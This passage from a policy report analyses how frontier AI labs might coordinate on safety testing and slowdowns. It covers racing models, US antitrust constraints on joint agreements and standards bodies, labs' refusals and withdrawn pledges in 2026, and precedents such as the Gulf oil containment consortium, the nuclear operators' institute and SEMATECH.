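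Both developers are therefore better off working safely when 50 is more than 75p, which means a risk of disaster above one-third. But without an agreement, safe behaviour spreads only if 50 + 0 is more than 150p + 75p, which requires a risk above 78 percent. Between those two thresholds, developers race even though all would be better off working safely. For any relative speed s, the thresholds are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s).

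The option to sign helps in this middle range. Enforcers are the most common type in its lower part, and safe outsiders become the most common as the risk rises. When the risk is below one-third, open racers win, which Han and colleagues consider the right outcome because racing then earns developers more. A rule that punished all unsafe work would suppress racing even when the risk is this low. But the model includes only developers' gains and losses, so a risk acceptable to them could still be unacceptable to the public.

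The penalty must not slow the developer that imposes it too much. In one version, punishment cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the enforcer's from 1 to 0.7, so the enforcer still finishes first. In another, punishing cuts the enforcer's speed to zero, so the cheat can win at 0.5, and some cheats survive. An outside institution can impose the penalty instead, with similar results and without slowing an honest developer.

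Signing may also have a cost in each round. By the model's formulas, with all the small amounts included, two developers who keep the agreement earn 51 per round. If the risk is 50 percent, two developers who race expect 38.5, so the agreement is worth joining at any cost up to 12.5. If the risk is 35 percent, they expect about 50, so a cost of 1 would wipe out the gain from joining. A high joining cost could therefore put off labs that consider the danger moderate.

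Han and colleagues suggest that legal contracts could enforce such agreements. That seems optimistic, because their model assumes every breach is visible, and a court would struggle to judge whether a lab had done enough testing. A contract could more easily require inspections and set a penalty for refusing one. An independent body should probably impose the penalty, since rivals that jointly slow down a competitor could face an antitrust case.

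### What US antitrust law puts at risk

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

Safety may not count as a benefit in this sense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids led to dangerous structures. One of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this decision arguably prevents courts from weighing safety gains against a loss of competition. Labs would do better to argue that a common test improves their products or helps customers compare them.

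The legal risk depends heavily on what the labs do together. The ratings below are a judgement based on the legal commentary.

| Joint work | Antitrust risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing technical warnings about attacks and flaws | Low | Federal agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threats was unlikely to be a problem |
| Developing test methods and running joint research | Fairly low | Courts would probably apply the rule of reason, and a federal statute can limit damages |
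| Setting common safety standards | Moderate | The standards are lawful if the process is fair, but members could use them to exclude a rival |
| Agreeing on release dates or the speed of development | High | A court could treat the agreement as a restriction on output |

According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the 2014 statement covered technical information such as the signatures of known threats, but not prices, output or strategic plans. The statement doesn't settle whether labs can coordinate the timing of releases. So a lab takes little antitrust risk by telling its rivals about a flaw in their models, but it should be careful about adding that it will delay its own launch until June because of the flaw.

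The statute in the second row is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA). It began in 1984 as a law for joint research, and American chip makers formed the consortium SEMATECH under its protection a few years later. Felstead explains that it guarantees qualifying joint ventures the rule of reason and may let them recover legal fees. It also limits damages to the actual loss, rather than the triple damages antitrust plaintiffs can normally claim. If a court found that a joint testing project had cost an excluded competitor $200 million, the labs would owe $200 million instead of $600 million. To get this limit, the labs have to notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing.

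The NCRPA excludes agreements that restrict output, so it wouldn't protect a joint pause. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* also describes the Act's protection as only partial and advises labs to involve the government. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent even a pause that the labs could verify.

The legal risk also depends on whether a lab acts alone. In its charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead points out that stopping could be a unilateral decision, while assisting would presumably need the other lab's consent and could therefore become an agreement to restrict output. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's six-week delay carried less legal risk than a joint delay would have,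 though a joint delay would have done more for safety.

### A standard is safer than a date

Antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp makes a similar distinction in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, published in his newsletter, The Monopoly Problem (2026). He thinks a naked agreement between labs to restrain innovation is unlikely to survive in court. He argues that profit-maximising companies can't be trusted to choose the best level of innovation for everyone else, and would probably choose much less. But he is optimistic about properly run standards organisations, because courts have long accepted them.

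The Supreme Court first approved standard setting by competitors in 1925, in a case about maple flooring. In a later case, *Eliason*, the court upheld an organisation's construction standards for commercial refrigerators because they gave manufacturers reasonable requirements in advance and gave states criteria for their own rules. A company that challenges such a standard must show that the organisation discriminated against it or that the conduct as a whole was clearly anticompetitive and unreasonable.

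According to Hovenkamp, members can also agree not to deploy a product that the organisation has found unsafe. This gives labs a lawful way to achieve some of what a pause would. They could probably agree not to release any model that fails a published test, with each lab free to launch as soon as its own model passes, whereas an agreement to release no new models before June would be legally risky. A test that no model could pass would amount to a pause, so the labs would need evidence that each requirement addresses a real danger.

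Hovenkamp's account of *Allied Tube* shows how members can abuse a standard. Makers of steel electrical conduit organised votes in a fire-safety association to keep out plastic conduit, whatever its merits. After the association reversed the decision under the threat of antitrust action, the use of plastic conduit grew rapidly. SAFA's founders could face a similar charge if they wrote a standard that only closed models could meet. Independent experts should therefore decide whether a model passes, and a lab should have no vote on a competitor's model.

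Legal risk also reduces the largest first tranche that labs can use. With three months between stages, the largest first tranche of Lab A's system was about 19. If a lawsuit also had a 10 percent chance of ending the cooperation at each stage, δ would fall from 0.88 to 0.79 and the largest first tranche to about 14.

### Did Anthropic need a waiver?

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations between labs. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, and that the three companies didn't need a waiver to talk about it.

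The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Lehane was defending conversations about safety, which the law largely allows. Amodei also wanted companies to agree to limit the speed of development, which is the riskiest item in the table. Later, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, which would be a much larger request than permission to talk.

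Current and former antitrust officials were mostly unsympathetic. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption are asking for protection from new competitors. His predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing laws were sufficient. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it, Mondaq reports.

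Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and argue that labs can hold properly structured safety talks in the meantime. Others have used the word "cartel". Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, is less hostile to the labs but also thinks they have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. His *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* lists several existing routes. Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies.

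The critics argue that the law already allows legitimate cooperation. Their case is strong for shared tests and incident reports but weaker for a joint slowdown, because it leaves unclear whether a slowdown would count as legitimate.

### Guidance, bills and a lawsuit

The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines for collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 they opened a joint inquiry into a replacement and took comments until May. They had issued nothing by July, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. By October the Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance, and Stanley Woodward, who was leading its antitrust division, said any frontier lab with a concern could have a meeting.

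A lab can also ask the department for a business review, in which officials say how they view a specific plan. Reviews suit a staged commitment because labs could seek one for joint testing now and another for common standards once they had drafted some. But each review takes time, and a favourable letter doesn't stop private companies or consumers from suing.

The antitrust risk is real. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit over alleged coordination between leading AI developers to slow progress. Hetzscholdt (2026) had an AI model write an analysis of the case, *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem*. It reports that the plaintiff sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, and suggests that the plaintiff will struggle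 to show that consumers have already suffered measurable harm. Even a weak case can make company lawyers more cautious about future meetings between labs.

Only a statute could protect labs from private suits with much certainty. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes a bill that Senators Jim Banks (Republican) and Adam Schiff (Democrat) backed in July 2026. It would create a narrow exemption for labs that share information about threats. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier that year. A limited search found neither the text of the Banks and Schiff bill nor any sign that Congress had passed an exemption, so the exemption's exact scope is unconfirmed.

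If Mills describes the bill correctly, it would mainly protect the kind of cooperation that is already safest. Felstead proposes going further and amending the NCRPA to allow output restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk. Labs would have to use a transparent process, and any restriction would be temporary and open to review. For example, labs could restrict output in response to a newly discovered dangerous capability, but not because of a general wish to slow down.

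Until Congress acts, antitrust law makes it legally risky to follow the advice to agree on the whole schedule at the start. If a contract for joint testing also commits the labs to negotiate release dates in its fourth stage, a plaintiff could argue that the first three stages were steps towards an illegal agreement. The labs could instead agree in advance on the schedule for payments, tests and standards, and let each lab choose its own release dates.

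## Why have labs refused, weakened or abandoned joint commitments?

A good contract protects labs that already want to cooperate. In 2026, some AI companies refused a joint body, Anthropic weakened a promise it had made alone, and the US government backed away from enforcing other labs' plans. None of these was a clear case of hold-up, because no lab had yet sunk enough into a joint project for a partner to exploit. Fear of hold-up may still have kept labs from investing, but distrust and free riding explain more of what happened.

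### Meta and Cohere refuse

In mid-August 2026, White House officials presented Hassabis's plan for a FINRA-style standards body to President Trump and to companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump then called Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call with Donald Trump* relays two accounts that Politico gathered. A senior White House official said Zuckerberg opposed the plan. Another person briefed on the call said he asked only that anyone appointed to such a body share Trump's preference for light regulation.

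Other company heads objected too. The Wall Street Journal reported that Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang each spoke to Trump separately, according to NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang Convinced Trump Not To Set Up AI Regulator*. They mainly argued that the body would give more power to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Yet in July Musk had called Hassabis's plan "a thoughtful framework overall", TechCentral reported. A company can praise a plan publicly without committing anything to it, so labs shouldn't count praise as a partner's first step.

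Zuckerberg wrote in August that delaying a model's release by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership" over China. He later argued that every lab has the incentive and the ability to train its models safely, and pointed out that Meta had slowed work on its Muse model without asking its rivals to slow down first.

His worry about China is reasonable, because Chinese labs would gain time if only American ones had to wait. Hassabis tried to address this by applying the test to every frontier model released in the US, wherever it came from. But TechCentral points out that he didn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall it.

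The argument about incentives is weaker. Meta's decision on Muse shows that a lab can act without waiting for a committee, but a lab's own incentives don't fully account for the harm its models could do to other people. Meta has also agreed to exchange warnings about flaws through the FMF, which it would hardly need to do if each lab could manage alone.

Zuckerberg then helped shape an alternative, the White House accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea for it to a conversation involving Zuckerberg, who had started thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. Under the accord each company chooses its own outside auditor, so he seems to object less to outside checks than to a shared body that his rivals could dominate.

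Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, raised a different objection on 13 September, when he accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. Two days later he told an investment summit in Toronto that solutions should come from the public and governments in consultation with industry, according to *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026).

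Gomez has a fair point, since Cohere could end up following rules that its competitors wrote. The competitors could also change those rules after Cohere had rebuilt its release process around them, so of all the objections in these disputes, his is the closest to a fear of hold-up. But no single change to the plan would satisfy both him and Zuckerberg, because Gomez wants governments to do more and Zuckerberg wants them to do less. Gomez also praised Trump for opposing self-regulation, two weeks before Trump signed an accord that relies on companies to police themselves.

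Distrust explains both refusals better than free riding does. But Huang also disputes the risk itself, saying that predictions of AI destroying humanity have no basis in science. A better-designed standards body might reassure Gomez, but it wouldn't persuade Huang that the risk is real.

### Do the leading labs need permission, or want protection?

David Sacks, an investor and former Trump AI czar who now chairs Trump's council of science advisers, answered Amodei's September essay by telling Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes his post at length. Sacks argued that the two companies have a duopoly at the frontier and can slow down without anyone's permission. He thought they already had a commercial reason to be careful, because they could be liable if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He saw their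 wish to suspend antitrust law as an attempt to form a cartel.

Anthropic's six-week delay in November supports part of his argument, because Anthropic didn't need a waiver for it. But two labs that slow down separately each have to guess what the other will do, and a third may overtake both. Permission to slow down separately also doesn't help labs build a common testing system.

Sacks also denied that METR is independent, calling it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Even if he is wrong, a favourable report from METR won't reassure rivals who believe him. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, lists financial links between Anthropic's investors and AI safety groups but gives no example of METR treating Anthropic leniently. Labs could reduce such suspicion by letting each partner choose one of the evaluators.

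The same column makes an economic argument for Sacks's charge of *regulatory capture*, in which companies gain control of the body that is supposed to regulate them. It argues that audits are a fixed cost that a large company can absorb and a start-up cannot, whereas liability grows with what a product does. If an audit cost $20 million a year, it would take 20 percent of a start-up's $100 million budget, but about 0.03 percent of the $60 billion in profit that the column says Meta made last year.

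This is a good reason to protect start-ups, but it doesn't explain why Meta refused. Meta can pay for audits more easily than Anthropic or OpenAI, neither of which had made an annual profit when the column appeared. Hassabis's plan would also exempt start-ups and academic systems, but a company that grows past the limit would owe the full $20 million at once. If each member instead paid a share of its revenue, its contribution to the shared body would rise gradually as it grew, though it would still have to pay its own compliance staff.

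### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company plans to have in place as its models become more capable. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the policy's promise to pause development if those safeguards weren't adequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

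If every lab followed such a rule, hardly any lab would have to pause. Suppose a lead counts as significant at three months. If Lab A is two months ahead of Lab B, and B is one month ahead of Lab C, all three can keep developing models without adequate safeguards and without breaking their promises. The rule is therefore weakest in a close race, when labs are under the most pressure to neglect safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that faces a high enough risk of disaster slows down for a while even without a promise, so the rule may add little to what a lab would do out of self-interest.

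Anthropic's old promise was also flawed because it required nothing from rivals. If Anthropic had paused for six months, no earlier agreement would have prevented the other labs from racing on while benefiting from the lower risk of a disaster at Anthropic. This would have been free riding rather than hold-up, because a pause doesn't build anything that a partner could use as leverage. If Anthropic was never going to keep the promise in a close race, it was better for other labs to learn this before they relied on it.

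Anthropic still held back a model after dropping the promise. In April it judged its most capable model too dangerous for general release and gave it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners, according to Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. It widened access in July, after the federal government approved. But this decision restricted only the release of one model, while the old promise had covered development.

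No partner could penalise Anthropic for changing a policy it had written for itself. Its rivals should remember this when judging its newer promise to give outside evaluators permanent access. A contract with METR requiring a year's notice before ending access would be more convincing than another commitment in a company policy.

### The standards body loses its enforcer

The plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a standards body with federal oversight stalled because a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan. Other AI companies may have contributed to the lack of support. NDTV Profit reported that officials told AI executives it was hard to agree on a regulatory framework because company heads kept taking their objections to Trump.

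*Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) describes a pattern in which plans for binding reviews became voluntary after companies contacted the government. By early September, the administration was choosing between a FINRA-style body funded by the labs and a voluntary scheme modelled on the film industry's ratings. Sacks had proposed the voluntary scheme and Musk supported it, according to *كواليس مكالمة زوكربيرغ وترامب حول تنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

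Without a government behind it, a standards body has little power over a lab that ignores it. According to TechCentral, Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, has noted that comparable international bodies worked because breaking their rules brought real penalties. Suppose holding back a model for testing costs a lab $50 million in lost sales but brings it only $20 million in benefits, so the lab will skip the test if it can. A fine of more than $30 million would make testing the better choice if the regulator caught every breach, but the fine would have to exceed $60 million if it caught only half. Partners in a staged commitment can refuse to take the next step, but that puts little pressure on a lab that never joined.

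However, a government can misuse its power over labs. In June 2026, one ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* recounts. Anthropic said there had been no rules or protocol for the negotiations that restored access.

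A permanent agency might not be much more predictable. Gadinis, a law professor, argues that any new federal AI regulator would answer to the White House, because a Supreme Court decision in June gave the president control over every federal agency except the Federal Reserve. Suppose a lab spends $200 million to meet the regulator's standards. The president could then replace the regulator's head, and the new head might demand new concessions before approving the lab's next model. The regulator would make hold-up by the lab's rivals less likely but hold-up by the government more likely.

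Gadinis would prefer an independent board that writes standards, with auditors checking compliance, as in accounting. International accounting standards began in 1973 with a committee run by the profession. In 2001 a board independent of the industry replaced the committee, after the SEC had refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. A voluntary body can therefore become more independent, but in this case it took 28 years and a regulator that could withhold recognition the profession wanted.

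Other governments could supply some of the missing enforcement. Since January 2026, California has required the largest labs to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. In November, Australia announced that it would make independent evaluation and rapid incident reporting compulsory for frontier labs that operate there, with a new regulator and significant penalties. But Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government hasn't set a starting date or said which models the law would cover. In Washington, more durable laws were still only ideas in early December, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026).

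### Does it matter that xAI is outside the Frontier Model Forum?

xAI wasn't on the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page in June 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum announced no new members in its updates over the following year. In July 2026 TechCentral called xAI the only major frontier lab outside the group. Whether it has joined since then is unconfirmed.

It is unclear why xAI stayed out of the FMF. It may not have wanted to join, or the FMF may not have admitted it, since members must have a proven commitment to safety and the ability to develop or deploy frontier models. Smaller developers such as Cohere might not meet the second requirement even if they wanted to join.

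xAI hasn't rejected all outside scrutiny. In May 2026 it agreed to let CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examine its models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It also signed the White House accord. A lab that distrusts its rivals may prefer government testing because it doesn't have to show them its failures.

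The harm from xAI's absence depends on what the Frontier Model Forum's members are trying to do. Suppose they want to lower the chance of a serious incident at any of the seven labs, meaning xAI and the Forum's six members. Suppose also that each lab has an independent 2 percent chance of such an incident in a year, and that sharing warnings would halve that chance for any lab that takes part. The chance of at least one incident is then about 13.2 percent if nobody shares, 7.7 percent if only the six members share, and 6.8 percent if all seven share. The members therefore get most of the benefit even if xAI never joins, and its absence gives them little reason to stop sharing.

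Joint funding is more fragile when the facility is costly. In the earlier example of a facility that costs 120 and is worth 40 to each of five labs, four labs can still gain 10 each if the fifth stays out. If a second lab leaves, the other three each pay 40 and gain nothing. The group may therefore tolerate one absence, but that absence gives each remaining lab more power to demand a discount by threatening to leave.

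xAI's absence would matter most for an agreement to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the chance of disaster depends on the most capable firm. If that firm is outside the agreement, the members can all slow down without making its models any safer. They would also fall further behind it, which gives them a reason to abandon the agreement.

### Could staging have prevented these failures?

Staging probably wouldn't have prevented the refusals, because Hassabis's plan already began with a voluntary stage. A company that objects to compulsory testing has a reason to block the voluntary stage too, however small it is. Better safeguards against control by rivals might have helped more, such as rules that expire after two years unless a majority of companies outside the founding group vote to renew them. That might reassure Cohere, but it wouldn't address Zuckerberg's worry about China.

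Staging could have helped most with Anthropic's promise to pause. The company could have promised a two-week pause, followed by another two weeks each time its main rivals had matched the last. If it had a three-month lead and nobody followed, it would have lost about 15 percent of that lead. But if its safeguards needed six months of work, two weeks wouldn't have made the model safe. Rivals that agreed to pause in turn would also have risked an antitrust case.

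Investing in stages could have limited what the labs would lose without the executive order, but it couldn't have saved the order, since that decision belonged to the White House. Test methods are useful whether or not testing is compulsory, so it makes sense for SAFA's founders to pay for those first. They could wait to build a large testing facility until they know whether a government will require anyone to use it.

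xAI might join the FMF in stages if distrust keeps it out. It could begin by exchanging technical warnings with the members and share reports of its own failures later. If it stays out because it already gets most of the benefits, even a small first step would take some effort and bring it little in return. The members could then put pressure on xAI by keeping more of those benefits to themselves, but they shouldn't withhold urgent warnings, because xAI's models might share a flaw the members had already found, which would put the public in danger too.

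## How did other industries pay for shared safety systems?

In other industries, reluctant rivals have paid for joint safety work, usually after one company's accident hurt them all. Oil companies in the Gulf of Mexico built a system for capping runaway wells, American nuclear operators began inspecting each other's plants, and chemical companies signed a common code. Chip makers founded their consortium in response to Japanese competition rather than for safety, but it is a useful comparison because its members paid every year and some left.

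| | Marine Well Containment Company | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | SEMATECH | Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Deepwater Horizon blowout, 2010 | Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | Market share lost to Japan | Bhopal gas leak, 1984, and public distrust |
| Who paid first | Four oil companies, a quarter each | Companies that ran reactors | 14 chip makers and the US government | Each company, for its own improvements |
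| Size of the first commitment | $1 billion | Yearly fees and staff on loan | Yearly dues, with two years' notice to leave | No joint facility |
| How others took part | Equal share and vote, or a fee per well | Every operator belonged | Same dues, US-owned firms only | Through the trade association |
| Pressure on a defector | No drilling permit without containment equipment | Insurance, other chief executives, the regulator | Later access to new equipment | Mostly peer pressure |
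| Result | Basic system in 7 months, full system in 4.5 years | Plants ran more of the time, with fewer emergency shutdowns | Members probably spent less on research | Members improved more slowly than the industry |

### A billion dollars to start drilling again

In April 2010, an oil well that BP was drilling from the Deepwater Horizon rig blew out, killing 11 workers and spilling oil into the Gulf of Mexico until BP capped the well on 15 July. Six days later, Chevron, ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil and Shell pledged $1 billion for equipment to contain future blowouts. They expected to pay operating costs on top of that, according to ConocoPhillips' *New oil spill containment system to protect Gulf of Mexico planned* (2010). *Oil groups form $1bn spill response unit* (McNulty, 2010) reports that each company would contribute a quarter and that the four initially left BP out.

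The four companies had a commercial reason to hurry. On 12 July the government had suspended most deepwater drilling until the end of November. Oilfield Technology's *Oil and gas consortium developing well blowout response measures* pointed out that the government would lift the suspension early only if the industry showed that it could contain a blowout. If a company lost $2 million a day while it couldn't drill, it would recover its $250 million share by starting 125 days sooner.

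The government lifted the suspension on 12 October, before the new system was ready. Four weeks later the Interior Department (2010) announced that it would check whether each company applying to drill in deep water had access to containment equipment. The founders had therefore pledged their money before they knew the exact rule, though they could roughly guess it. By early 2011 officials had approved four wells whose applications cited the joint system, according to Maritime Professional's *MWCC Membership Grows*. The permits made it worthwhile to keep paying until the system was finished, as the completion bonus does in the models of gradual contribution.

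The pledge was large and immediate, but the companies built the system in two stages. They began with existing equipment, including what BP had used on its own well. ExxonMobil announced that BP had handed this over as part of its plan to join. The interim system was ready on 17 February 2011 and could handle 60,000 barrels a day in water up to 8,000 feet deep. Massey, the joint company's chief executive, told Congress in *Testimony on "Gulf of Mexico"* (2011) that the full system would follow in 2012 and handle 100,000 barrels a day at up to 10,000 feet. It arrived in January 2015, according to The Maritime Executive's *MWCC Accepts Expanded Containment System* (2015). Without the interim system, the companies would have had nothing of their own to show the regulator for almost four more years.

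Some of the spending was also recoverable. Drilling Contractor reports that one of the two ships in the full system was a converted oil tanker. The owners could presumably have sold it or returned it to ordinary work. The capping stack, the device that seals a well, has hardly any other use.

BP and five more oil companies had joined by 31 March 2011, when the formation period ended. Massey told a federal advisory committee that all ten members then had an equal share and an equal vote. If equal shares meant equal payments, each founder's part of the first $1 billion fell from $250 million to $100 million. Companies that pay first may therefore carry the extra cost for only a few months, if the others have a strong reason to join.

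Companies that did not join could pay to use the system for a single well. This fee limits free riding without forcing a small company to buy a tenth of the system. But a company that has already leased an oil field and needs a permit has little power to negotiate the fee. Many smaller companies worried about cost and access, and took an interest in a cheaper system from Helix, a contractor that had helped contain BP's well. A second supplier limits what the first can demand. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) describes both systems.

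The National Commission doubted that the joint company would keep up with new technology. After the Exxon Valdez tanker spill in 1989, the oil industry promised to fund research into spill response, partly through another non-profit, but soon forgot the promise. A large investment in equipment doesn't commit anyone to pay for next year's maintenance. Both containment systems were also designed for a repeat of the last disaster, and neither could have contained a blowout like the 1979 Gulf blowout, when the rig collapsed on top of the well.

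### Why nuclear operators let their peers inspect them

The nuclear operators' joint body needed people more than equipment, so its members could pay for it year by year. In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. In October a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and in December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how operators that had kept to themselves before the accident came to see an unsafe operator as a threat to them all, because voters and officials who lost faith in one plant were likely to turn against the rest.

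Each operator pays according to the number of reactors it owns. The 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 for each of the country's 104 reactors. An operator that distrusted the others didn't have to risk much money, but it did have to let them see its failures.

The National Commission describes how the inspections worked in 2010. About 20 inspectors visited each site for two weeks every two years. A third of them were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other operators for that inspection only. They watched how people did their jobs, including in simulated emergencies, rather than working through a checklist. The operator then had to say how it would fix each problem they found.

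The Institute gave every plant a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president read out all the grades to the 26 chief executives in a private room, and anyone whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. At the dinner, before a larger audience, the Institute named only the plants with a 1. It sent useful lessons to the whole industry without naming the plant they came from.

This privacy makes it easier for operators to admit mistakes, but the public has to take the results on trust. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes the Institute's success to the involvement of chief executives and the private reviews, rather than to federal authority or costly penalties. That probably understates the role of penalties, because the Institute told the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), about serious problems at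 a plant, and the NRC could shut the plant down.

The operators insured their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by the companies it insures. Its staff could see the Institute's grades, and it charged plants with the best grades less. An operator that left the Institute would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, or risk losing its cover, and no operator had ever tried. Because the operators owned the insurer, an accident at one plant would also cost the others money, so they had a direct financial interest in honest grades.

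The Institute needed most of a decade to prove that it could discipline a member. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where they learned of employees sleeping on the job. The owner's response didn't satisfy them, and the NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by the Institute then condemned the owner's plan for restarting it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, and after that operators knew that a bad report could end a career.

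American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time a year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 percent of the time in the three years before August 2010, according to Claims Journal. Automatic emergency shutdowns also became much less common. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the Institute, because the NRC regulated the same plants throughout and every operator was a member, which leaves no non-members for comparison. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether inspectors can be impartial when the industry pays them.

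### Chip makers who paid yearly, and three who left

SEMATECH's members also paid every year, but the government paid almost half of the total. Fourteen American chip makers founded the consortium in 1987 to improve their manufacturing methods. Each owed 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and the Department of Defense matched their contributions up to $100 million a year. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) describes these terms.

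Members had to give two years' notice before leaving, so each was always committed to two more years of dues, or at most $30 million. This gave the other members two years to adjust before a departing member's payments stopped.

SEMATECH's minimum and maximum dues favoured large companies. A firm with sales of $20 million owed $1 million, or 5 percent, while one with sales of $3 billion owed $15 million, or half a percent. Executives at smaller firms, such as Cypress Semiconductor, said they couldn't afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more at its Texas laboratory. They also expected to have little say over SEMATECH's research.

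SEMATECH began by buying equipment, testing it on its own production lines and passing on what it learned. From about 1990 it gave more of its money to equipment makers. Its spending on this work rose from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million of a $233 million budget in 1991. LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had abandoned its original goal of developing processes for more advanced chips.

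The advantages of membership had also shrunk. At first, equipment makers that SEMATECH had helped couldn't sell the resulting machines to non-members for a year. Non-members and the equipment makers objected, and SEMATECH suspended the rule in late 1991, though members could still get new machines six to nine months early. The first two companies left only weeks later. The companies that left blamed the change in research, but free riding had also become more attractive.

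Irwin and Klenow tested two explanations of what the SEMATECH consortium did. Members' total research spending should have risen if SEMATECH made them pay for research that each would otherwise have left to its rivals because it mostly benefited others, and fallen if it mainly stopped them from duplicating each other's work. Irwin and Klenow compared members with non-members from 1970 to 1993, allowing for lasting differences between companies and for good and bad years. They estimated that SEMATECH lowered members' research spending by about 1.4 percent of sales, or $300 million a year, which was 9 percent of the industry's total research spending.

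Their model also suggests how much the government's money mattered. Suppose the 14 members were identical, and each dollar of SEMATECH's research saved each member θ dollars of its own. If a member paid 1 percent of its sales, the 14 together paid 14 times as much, and the government doubled that. Each member's total research spending would then fall by

**28θ − 1 percent of its sales.**

This equals 1.4 percent when θ is about 0.086. A dollar of joint research therefore saved each member about 8.6 cents, or about $1.20 across all 14. Without the government's half, each member would have saved only 0.2 percent of its sales (14 × 0.086 − 1), and a modest disagreement about the research could have made leaving worthwhile.

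*SEMATECH Revisited*, published by the National Academies in 2003, calls Irwin and Klenow's estimated effect small and only marginally significant. "Marginally significant" seems harsh, because the four estimates based on sales are all more than 2.5 times their standard errors. Better reasons for doubt are that Irwin and Klenow had data on only 6 of the 14 members, and that the companies that joined may have differed from the rest in ways the method missed. They also couldn't tell whether SEMATECH made its members more productive.

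If labs shared a testing facility, their total spending on safety might fall too. That wouldn't necessarily mean they were neglecting safety, since three labs gain little by each writing the same test. It would be more worrying if they also gave up tests that differed from the shared ones.

### A code with weak sanctions

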